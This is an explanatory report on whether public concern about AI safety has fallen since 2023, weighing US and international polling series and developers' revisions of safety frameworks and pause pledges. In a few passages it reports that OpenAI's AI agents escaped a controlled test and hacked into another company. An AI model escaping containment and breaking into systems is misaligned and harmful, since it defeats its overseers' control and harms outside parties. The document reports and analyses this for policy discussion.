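# Is public concern about AI safety declining, and does it change what AI developers do?

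## The claim that concern is fading, and the steps of the argument

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People may misuse a system, for instance to build a weapon or break into a computer network. A system may also act against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop, which researchers call loss of control. Much of the work on preventing both happens inside the companies that build the systems, under rules those companies wrote themselves. Since 2024, commentators have worried that outsiders cared a great deal about AI safety in 2023 but have cared less since, which has left the companies free to relax their rules.

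The companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one. This use of "frontier" dates from 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, quotes a definition from that year by Anderljung and colleagues, who used the term for models with capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft soon adopted it when they set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research.

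A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first such framework, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic (2026) describes the original design of its policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, the company should bring in stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of the files that make it up. Anthropic put the third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025, with filters that block dangerous requests and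 answers.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law obliges the developer to keep. The best-known set dates from July 2023, when the White House obtained eight promises from seven companies, a group that later grew to 15. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) summarises these as promises to make sure products were safe before release, to secure the companies' systems, and to earn public trust. Safety frameworks also began as voluntary commitments. California, New York and the European Union have since started requiring developers to publish them, but developers still decide most of what they contain.

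### Why the story starts in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and its rapid spread introduced AI to people who had never thought about it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and prominent AI researchers signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May he and other leading figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The White House commitments followed in July. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to share safety test results with the federal government, and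 in November 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Press coverage that year also dwelt on algorithmic bias, misinformation and lost jobs, according to *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk. No earlier year had combined so many warnings with so much government activity, so people compare later years with 2023.

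### The four premises

Outside concern, in what follows, means the worry of the general public and the attention of governments, together with pressure from customers, investors and campaigners. Competitive pressure means the revenue, investment or technical lead that a developer expects to lose if it is slower or more cautious than its rivals. With those two terms the argument runs:

1. Outside concern about AI safety has fallen since 2023.
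2. Developers invest in safety partly because of outside concern.
3. Competitive pressure pulls the other way, so when concern falls, developers weaken their commitments.
4. The weakening that critics report came about in this way.

A change weakens a commitment if it lets the developer do something it had promised not to do, or skip something it had promised to do. Critics mainly cite the promise to pause. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds the fair caution that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of the index's seven reviewers share that outlook.

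Premises 1 to 3 give a reason to expect weaker commitments. Premise 4 is a historical claim, and someone could accept the first three and still think that Anthropic or Meta changed its policy for an unrelated reason.

### Who has made the claim

Commentators began to declare the AI safety movement finished in May 2024, after Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024), published on 16 May, presented fast release as Silicon Valley's new consensus ("doomer" is a disparaging term for someone who expects AI to cause catastrophe). Tyler Cowen, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote that people would remember May 2024 as the month the AI safety movement died, and that it had peaked with the pause letter of March 2023. His column was republished as The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He cited a Senate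 working group whose guidance favoured federal support for AI research, a spring of major product releases, and stock markets at new highs, which he did not expect to see if the end of the world were near. On 21 May, Capelouto's *The AI safety movement is waning* (2024) reported Cowen's view alongside that of the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, who took thin attendance at that month's summit in Seoul as a sign that progress towards a global agreement was faltering. Yet the news that prompted the article was that 16 companies had just made new safety commitments in Seoul.

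Cowen wrote about senators, investors and academics, and Stokel-Walker about delegates. Neither offered evidence about the general public, and most later versions of the claim don't either. Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an investor's newsletter written between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration, described a safety debate "much cooler" than the year before. It also reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were by then submitting their strongest models to the British government's AI Safety Institute or its American counterpart for testing before release, so government testing had grown while the debate cooled. The newsletter came close to premise 4 when it said that large companies "are swayed by the political climate to some extent". Investors in AI have some reason to welcome a cooler debate, so they are less reliable judges of how far it had cooled.

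Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has no such reason, but he made the same claim. He made it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026 and covered the next day by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei wrote that worry peaked in 2023–2024 and that since then "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions". He blamed a backlash against sensational voices who had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year by an opponent of the people giving the warnings, offers much the same explanation. But Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton, and found them still committed to the cause.

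Anthropic came closer than any other developer to endorsing premise 4 when, on 24 February 2026, it replaced its framework with a version that no longer committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The company gave three reasons: its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, there was "an anti-regulatory political climate", and the strictest of the old requirements would be very hard for one company to meet alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* quoted the remark and also tied the change to the politics of the Trump administration. Together, Kaplan's reason and the political one cover most of the four-premise argument, and both come from the company itself.

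Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, disagreed about the cause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from the same day, he wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and had not prompted the revision, which was mainly meant to fix design flaws. The "political climate" in Anthropic's announcement also refers to what governments were willing to do. So even the company's account supports a claim that governments lost interest, but gives no evidence about whether the public did.

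Some writers reject premise 1 outright. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes AI safety as a fringe concern that became a mainstream political priority in under three years. Its evidence comes largely from 2023 (the executive order, the Bletchley declaration, the founding of the British safety institute), so it shows that concern rose that year but not whether it lasted.

### Public concern, salience and official attention

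People disagree about premise 1 partly because they use "concern" to mean different things. Public concern is how worried people say they are about AI in surveys. For example, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of US adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others. A voter can tell a pollster she is worried about AI but still choose a senator based on grocery prices. Official attention is how much governments and legislatures say and do about AI safety.

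In the United States, federal attention to AI safety declined in early 2025 while public attitudes towards AI became more negative. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on the first day of his second term, and his administration later cancelled the requirement that developers share safety test results, as the Associated Press recounts in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Between December 2024 and March 2025, Americans became more sceptical of AI and less excited about it, according to a survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, although scepticism about AI is broader than concern about its safety.

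The distinction also affects whether the argument is valid. Premise 1 looks strongest when it is about governments. But if developers pay attention mainly to customers and to the voters who might one day demand regulation, governments could lose interest without much effect on what developers do. Premises 1 and 2 would then both be true, but of different kinds of concern, so the conclusion would not follow from them.

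### What would refute each premise

The claim that concern has fallen (premise 1) fails if two conditions are both met: comparable samples asked the same survey questions are at least as worried as in 2023, and governments are doing at least as much about safety as they were then. If only the first condition is met, a narrower claim remains, that concern has fallen among officials. This is hard to test. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, and they warn that small changes in wording can produce very different answers.

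The size of an online audience is a poor measure of public concern. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he posted a warning that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and the post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, interprets the difference as a sign that the public had become more willing to listen, partly because of anger over data centres. He also points out that this kind of attention attracts more attention and can make agreement look far wider than it is.

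Evidence against premise 2 would be safety work unrelated to outside concern, such as testing that was equally thorough whether or not anyone was watching. Anthropic's move to stricter safeguards in May 2025 may be an example, because it came four months after Trump repealed the executive order and the company credits its own framework for it. But premise 2 is only that safety work depends partly on outside concern, and Anthropic wrote that framework in 2023, when outside concern was rising. Karnofsky has doubts about premise 4 but accepts something like premise 2. He expects other companies to feel pressure to report honestly on their risks, and he thinks the amount of pressure "depends on the general level of concern for AI risks".

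According to premise 3, rivalry pushes developers towards looser promises and outside concern holds them back. Kaplan's remark supports the part about rivalry. So does the judgement of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Future of Life Institute's panel, that the race for capabilities "has become more extreme" while companies backed away from earlier commitments. Neither statement shows that outside concern had been restraining developers. Premise 3 would be wrong if developers with close rivals kept or tightened their commitments while concern was falling. It would also be wrong if commitments loosened at the same rate whether concern was high or low, because competition alone would then explain the loosening.

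In the autumn of 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all spoke in favour of restraint within days of one another, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. The public was alarmed at the time, and premise 3 would roughly predict that rivals call for a slowdown when concern rises. But Amodei said he changed his mind because current systems supply far more evidence of what they can do and how they fail. He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models could not yet carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. The four premises leave out what developers learn from their own models, which could strengthen or weaken their commitments.

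Premise 4 has to be tested against particular decisions. If a developer loosened a promise while public and official concern were both high or rising, it cannot have done so because concern had dropped. Records or testimony of another motive can also refute the premise, though an employee's account of his company's motives needs support from elsewhere. A developer might also be imitating a rival. GovAI's analysts worry that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and a company that did so would be following Anthropic's example, whatever the public or the government thought at the time. Showing that a revision was sensible does not refute premise 4. GovAI's analysts think it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that a company won't follow in practice, and they may be right, but a developer that drops such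 a promise has still weakened its commitment.

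## What repeated polls show about the level of concern

To find out whether concern has fallen, a pollster has to repeat the same question in the same words. The longest American series that comes close to this standard is from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Six times since 2021, Pew has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results for all adults, and its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) adds the split by age. The table shows the percentage of people who felt more concerned than excited.

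| Date of survey | Adults surveyed | Margin of error (points) | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | ±1.6 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | ±1.4 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | ±1.4 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | ±1.6 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | ±1.6 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
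| June 2026 | 3,488 | ±1.8 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the rise came in the first seven months of 2023. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Pew found concern only one point higher than the year before. By August 2023 it had jumped to 52%. The jump isn't explained by more people having heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) shows that concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among people who had heard a little.

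Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 99* (2022), the survey of November 2021, used slightly different wording from the five later surveys. Its 10,260 respondents answered a question about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The later surveys all shared the same wording, so the comparison with 2023 is sound. But the question measures general unease, and doesn't distinguish people who fear for their jobs from people who fear a catastrophe.

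### Which changes are larger than chance

Pew asks a few thousand people in order to estimate what all US adults think, so two surveys can differ by luck even if nobody has changed their mind. The margin of error measures that luck. A margin of 1.4 points means that about 95 samples in 100 would land within 1.4 points of the answer the whole population would give. A change between two surveys contains the error of both, so its margin is larger than either one. For two separate samples with margins m₁ and m₂, the formula is:

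margin of the change = √(m₁² + m₂²)

Concern fell from 52% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, a dip just within the range that chance could produce. The margin of error was 1.4 points in the earlier survey (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2023) and 1.6 points in the later one (Pew Research Center, 2025), so the margin of error for the change is √(1.4² + 1.6²) = √4.52, or about 2.1 points.

The jump from 38% to 52%, by contrast, was about seven times its margin of error. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 119 Internet & Science Topline* (2023) gives a margin of 1.4 points for December 2022, the same as for the following summer, so the margin of the change is √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2.0 points.

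The dip is close to the margin of error, so a slight decline may have happened. Pew publishes whole numbers, so a reported fall of 2 points could be anything between 1 and 3. Some of the same people also probably answered in both years, because Pew draws on a standing panel, and that overlap tends to make the true margin of error for a change smaller than the formula suggests. Any decline had reversed by June 2026, when the figure was back at 52%.

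Overall concern among Americans has held steady because a rise among younger adults has offset a fall in another large group, people aged 50 to 64. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Smaller groups have wider margins of error. Pew put the margin for a group of 789 people in 2023 at 5.3 points. But even if each age group's figure had a margin of 7 points, the margin for the change would be 9.9 points, and both changes exceed that. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 also fell in each successive survey (59%, 56%, 52%, 47%), which would rarely happen by chance.

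Concern also moved in opposite directions in the two parties. In its June 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2025) found that concern had fallen by 9 points among Republicans since 2023 and risen from 46% to 51% among Democrats. Republicans had just taken the White House, so an official who listened mainly to Republican voters in 2025 could have concluded that the public was becoming less concerned about AI.

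AI experts were less concerned than the public in 2024. When Pew surveyed 1,013 of them between August and October, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025). Among the public, who were asked the same question that August, the figures were 11% and 51%. Pew has only one such survey of experts, so it can't show whether they had become less worried. But a commentator who spent 2024 among AI researchers and investors could easily have overestimated how relaxed the public was about AI.

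### The best evidence for a decline

The polling company Gallup and Bentley University run a survey on business and society each spring. Since 2023, they have asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both, and whether people trust businesses to use it responsibly. Unlike Pew, they recorded a fall in concern that was far too large to be due to chance.

| Date of survey | Adults surveyed | More harm than good | Equal harm and good | More good than harm | More harm than good, ages 18–29 | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" |
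|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5,458 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 21% |
| April–May 2024 | 5,835 | 31% | 56% | 13% | 27% | 23% |
| May 2025 | 3,007 | 31% | 57% | 12% | 36% | 31% |
| May 2026 | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% | 47% | 27% |

The share of all adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2024. The margin of error for that change is about 2.8 points, based on margins of 1.8 points for 2023 and 2.1 for 2024. The 2023 results come from Bentley-Gallup (2023). The 2024 results come from Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), except for the margin of error, which comes from Bentley-Gallup (2024). *Americans Express Real Concerns* also reported that 77% had little or no trust in businesses, which leaves 23% who had some.

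Gallup's surveys provide the strongest polling support for premise 1. When Tyler Cowen and others declared the AI safety movement finished in May 2024, Gallup had just completed a survey in which Americans had become less negative about AI. Trust also rose by 8 points over the following year. Gallup (2025) attributed the fall since 2023 in the share answering "more harm" to older Americans.

Even so, the easing was modest. Most of the people who left the "more harm" group moved to the middle. The share who saw equal harm and good rose by 6 points in the first year, while the share who saw more good rose by 3. Even in the most favourable survey, people who saw more harm outnumbered those who saw more good by more than two to one. The initial 40% may also have been unusually high because some respondents were reacting to recent news. Gallup ran its first survey from 8 to 15 May 2023, a few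 weeks after the open letter calling for a pause and in the same month that Geoffrey Hinton left Google.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose 8 points to 39% in 2026, reversing most of the earlier 9-point decline. Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults on 4–11 May, about as many as in 2025. Even if each survey had a margin of error of 2.5 points, the margin for the change would be about 3.5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise. Trust in businesses with AI fell from 31% to 27%, so more than half of its earlier gain remains. A defender of premise 1 can still point out that this trust is slightly higher than in 2023, although nearly three-quarters of Americans have little or none.

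Young adults drove much of the reversal here too. In 2023 they were less likely than the average American to think AI did more harm than good, but by 2026 they were more likely to, with 47% holding that view. The share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41% in a single year. Pew and Gallup use different panels and questions, so their agreement about under-30s is better evidence than either result alone.

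Press reports have sometimes confused the dates. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*, an article on a Turkish news site, gives 31% as the figure for 2023, but that was the figure for 2024 and 2025. The mistake hides the only large decline in the American data, making a fall and recovery look like a steady rise.

A newer series suggests the opposite trend to Gallup's latest results. JUST Capital (2026), a non-profit that studies how companies behave, reported that optimism about AI grew between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, although concerns about safety persisted. Its research covers investors and corporate leaders as well as the public. The two surveys were only half a year apart, so they can't show whether opinion has changed since 2023.

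### How strongly people worry

Pew's question measures whether concern or excitement is stronger, so it misses growing worry among people who were already more concerned than excited. Someone who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and badly frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Questions that ask how worried people are can detect this change, and worry rose after 2023 in two American poll series that ask them.

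Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025 and found that 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. The survey's margin of error was 3 points. If the earlier survey had the same margin, the margin of error for the change is about 4.2 points, so the increase is probably real. Worry rose by 13 points among voters under 30 and among liberals, and by 11 among independents. Pew's total barely moved over roughly the same two years. The difference may be partly because Fox News surveyed registered voters and Pew surveyed all adults, but it would also appear if people who were already concerned became more worried.

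Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, asks US adults how much they worry in their daily lives about AI's effects on themselves and society. It estimated that the share who worried only a little or not at all fell from 72% in April 2023 (2,444 responses) to 56% in February to April 2025 (about 5,600 respondents). The share who worried at least a fair amount therefore rose from 28% to about 44%.

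Rethink Priorities summarises these changes with the probability of superiority. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the later survey is more worried than a randomly chosen person from the earlier one, with ties split evenly, so 0.5 means no change. The result for early 2025 was 0.59 compared with April 2023, 0.57 compared with June 2023, and only 0.51 compared with July to September 2024. Worry had therefore risen modestly since the months when it is supposed to have peaked, and most of that rise had happened by mid-2024. The researchers thought worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, but they wanted another survey before concluding that it had.

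Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, asks people whether their view is closer to the statement that AI has tremendous potential to improve their lives or the statement that it "presents significant risks to my quality of life" through job loss, loss of privacy or abuse of data. The group's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that the share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in the first survey to 49% in January 2026, while the share choosing the benefits fell from about 52% to 43%. The group dates its first survey to 2020 in one place and to August 2023 in another. If 2020 is right, much of the change could have come before 2023, so the series is weak evidence about the years since. It does match the other polls on age, with 60% of people aged 18 to 24 choosing the risks. People aged 25 to 34 were the exception, with 57% choosing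 the benefits.

The most recent of these American surveys is a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Gallup and Pew had finished their 2026 surveys before OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. The Reuters/Ipsos poll came after that disclosure, and also after Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic. Its main results were:

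- 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while the rest were unsure or did not answer.
- 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.
- 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing.
- 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important for the United States, while 23% thought staying ahead of other countries was.
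- 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight.

Most respondents also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. The levels are high, but Reuters and Ipsos have only asked about AI's impact on society since March 2026, so their results can't be compared with 2023. The 39% was the highest reading so far, 3 points above August's. Each survey has a margin of error of 3 points, which makes the margin for the change about 4.2 points, so the increase could be due to chance. By this measure, concern did not rise nearly as much after a summer of alarming news as it did in early 2023.

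### Why the readings differ so much

In 2025, the share of Americans worried about AI was 31%, 44%, 50% or 63%, depending on the survey. The surveys asked different questions, so a reader could make concern appear to rise or fall by choosing which results to compare over time.

Two polls from early 2023 show how much wording can affect results. In January, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In April, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and found that 48% did. Opinion is unlikely to have moved 39 points towards optimism in three months, especially when Pew recorded a surge in concern over the same period. The Monmouth question described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have brought hostile robots to mind. The Rethink Priorities survey also offered more gradations of good and harm to choose from. In Monmouth's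 poll, 46% said the harm and good would be equal, while 19% took the neutral position in Rethink Priorities' poll.

Whether a poll offers a middle option affects its results, because so many people have mixed feelings about AI. In 2026, 37% of adults chose Pew's middle answer and 52% chose Gallup's. Research!America offers no middle position except "not sure", so people with mixed feelings have to choose a side or give no view, which raises its figures for both benefits and risks. A middle answer also affects what a trend means. When Gallup's "more harm" figure fell in 2024, most of the people who left that group said instead that the harms and benefits were about equal, and some of them may have been nearly as worried as before.

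How pollsters describe the surrounding debate has a smaller effect on the answers. YouGov polls in spring 2023 found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause in some kinds of AI research. In one version, YouGov told respondents that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed the letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had signed it, added that other leaders disagreed, and found 51% support.

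How pollsters recruit people can also affect the level of concern they measure. Pew recruits its panel mainly by writing to a random sample of home addresses, and it lends a tablet and an internet connection to people who have none. By the summer of 2023, the recruitment surveys had a response rate of 11%, 71% of the people invited from them had joined, 49% of those were still active, and 87% of active members answered the questions on AI. The cumulative response rate was therefore about 3%. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, party, internet use and other characteristics, but weighting can't fully correct the results if people who keep answering online surveys feel differently about technology.

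Gallup also selects its panel at random. For its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities used Prolific, a website whose members sign up to take surveys. It then used multilevel regression and poststratification, a method that estimates the opinion of each type of person (by age, sex, race, income, education and party) and weights those estimates by how common each type is in the population. This corrects for having too many graduates in the sample, for example, but not for bias that arises if graduates who take online surveys like technology more than other graduates do.

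Live interviewers telephoned 746 of Fox News's respondents, and the rest answered online after receiving a text message. Some people may admit more or less worry to an interviewer than they would online. Pew added some telephone interviews after June 2024, although most of its panel still answers online.

These problems distort the level of concern more than the trend, provided the pollster uses the same methods each time. Pew's 52% may overstate or understate the share of Americans who lean towards concern. But it could hide a large decline since 2023 only if the bias had grown over three years by about as much as real concern fell. That could happen, but it is hard to see why it would also have happened to Gallup's separate panel, which returned to its 2023 level in the same spring.

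### Trends outside the United States

The largest international series is the AI Monitor, which the polling company Ipsos has run each year since 2022. Among other things, it asks people whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), attitudes shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and have changed little since, the same pattern Pew found in the United States. Ipsos links the shift to the arrival of ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's annual report on AI (2026) records that the share of people who were nervous rose by 2 percentage points in 2025, to 52% of 23,216 adults in 30 countries.

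Ipsos has changed which countries it surveys over the years, and the 2026 survey covered 32. The average can shift because a calmer or more anxious country has joined, so a change of 2 points means little. The finding that opinion has stayed roughly level is more reliable. Ipsos also found in 2026 that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide, and that often the same people felt both. On Pew's three-way question, those people would give a single answer in the middle.

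British surveys also show concern rising, but they show less about what happened afterward. Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey in which the share of people in the UK who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits grew by 5 percentage points between July 2022 and August 2023. They also cite polls that repeatedly asked people whether they worried that machines would take over their type of work in their lifetime. The share who were fairly or very worried rose from 18% in 2019 to 28% in early 2025 in Britain, and from 23% in 2021 to 31% in the United States. These polls were too far apart to show what happened in any one year. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of people in Great Britain said in the 2026 AI Monitor that products and services using AI made them nervous.

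Surveys commissioned by Google show opinion more favourable to AI. In the third, Ipsos (2026) found that 58% of people across 21 countries preferred to foster advances in science through AI innovation, while 41% preferred to protect affected industries through regulation. Earlier surveys gave much the same result, so this series also shows little change in opinion. However, the wording suits a company that sells AI, and respondents who wanted regulation to prevent accidents or misuse had no option that matched their view.

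Steady averages can again hide opposite trends. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that enthusiasm is growing in some countries and falling in others. People in Asia and Latin America are more likely to be excited, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. Americans are unusually worried. *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025) describes a Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, compared with about half in the United States. California, New York and the European Union, which now require developers to publish safety frameworks, are all in the more nervous regions.

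## What people fear from AI and how much weight they give it

People who tell pollsters that AI frightens them may be thinking of their jobs or electricity bills rather than safety. Those fears give developers little reason to test their models for dangerous capabilities or keep a promise to pause. Many people also worry about things that never affect how they vote. So a poll showing worry about AI leaves open which harms people have in mind and how much those harms matter to them compared with everything else.

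The surveys of 2025 and 2026 cover five fears worth distinguishing: job losses, data centres (the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on), misuse of AI by people, loss of control over AI, and human extinction. People who fear extinction may be thinking of misuse or loss of control, since either could in principle lead to it.

### Which harms worry people most

The largest survey of these fears comes from an AI developer, Anthropic (2026), which had YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents read a list of 20 possible harms, flagged each one that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. 64% were at least "somewhat worried", the second point on the scale, about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. Job loss was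 the most common worry in every state and in both parties. The national margin of error was 0.6 percentage points.

People cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue", the item closest to loss of control. In Anthropic's other results, most respondents were "not worried" about 17 of the 20 harms, while more than half worried about the other three. At least a quarter had some worry about each harm, so between a quarter and a half of Americans worried about AI going rogue in late 2025. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* captioned the results as real-world anxiety beating science fiction. That is fair as a ranking, but a fear shared by at least one person in four is not unusual. Anthropic sells AI and campaigns for regulation, so it gains from evidence that people want oversight. It had no obvious reason to understate the fear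 of rogue AI, which its leaders often discuss.

CBS News and YouGov asked more directly about misuse and loss of control in a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. They preferred slowing AI down to stopping it altogether, which very few wanted. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

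In October, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked a different kind of question. They used Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, an online panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling, and asked how great the risk was that the growth of AI would lead to various outcomes. ABC's report, in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, gives the shares who saw a "high risk":

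- 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems
- 65% for the elimination of many jobs
- 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI
- 54% for greater economic inequality
- 33% for human extinction

The hacking figure is hard to classify because a respondent might have pictured a criminal giving orders to a chatbot, or an AI system breaking into a network on its own, as OpenAI's agents had done that summer. The extinction figure measures how likely respondents thought extinction was, not how much it worried them. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might not call that a high risk, but could still find it more frightening than losing a job. Democrats (40%) were more likely than Republicans (24%) to see a high risk of extinction.

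A Politico poll taken a month earlier found a similar level of concern using different wording. Public First, a London research firm unrelated to the American political fund of the same name, surveyed 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September. Of these, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that more than half of Americans believed AI could wipe out humanity, which is true only if the moderate group is included. Without that group, the figure is 37%, close to the 33% in the October poll.

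The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation. These answers are weaker evidence of fear than they look, because people can call a goal important without giving anything up, and can value human control highly while feeling confident that it will last.

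### Whether fear of losing control has grown

The same Associated Press article described loss of control as an increasingly pressing concern. That may be right, but the long-running polls can't confirm it. Pew has asked about AI in general since 2021 and Gallup since 2023, so their results combine fear of a rogue system with fear of unemployment.

The two YouGov surveys are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In Anthropic's survey in late 2025, fewer than half of Americans worried about AI going rogue. In the CBS News survey in September 2026, most worried that models would harm people on their own. But Anthropic's respondents had to pick this worry from a list of 20, whereas CBS News asked about it directly, and direct questions tend to draw out more worry. CBS News also interviewed people while researchers' warnings and calls for a slowdown were getting publicity. Fear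 of losing control probably grew in 2026, but these surveys can't show by how much.

Views about the speed of AI development look steadier. In February 2026, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The October AP-NORC poll found 64%, after a summer of alarming incidents. The wording differed, and 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of its three answers about speed. Even so, a large rise in alarm between the polls should have produced a wider gap.

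The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked identical questions of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. According to its topline report, 39% in both surveys expected AI's impact on the country over the next decade to be negative, and 18% in the second expected it to be positive. Annenberg's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that data centres became much less welcome between the two surveys, so they can become more unpopular while opinion of AI itself stays the same. The second survey ended just before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, so it can't show how that news affected people.

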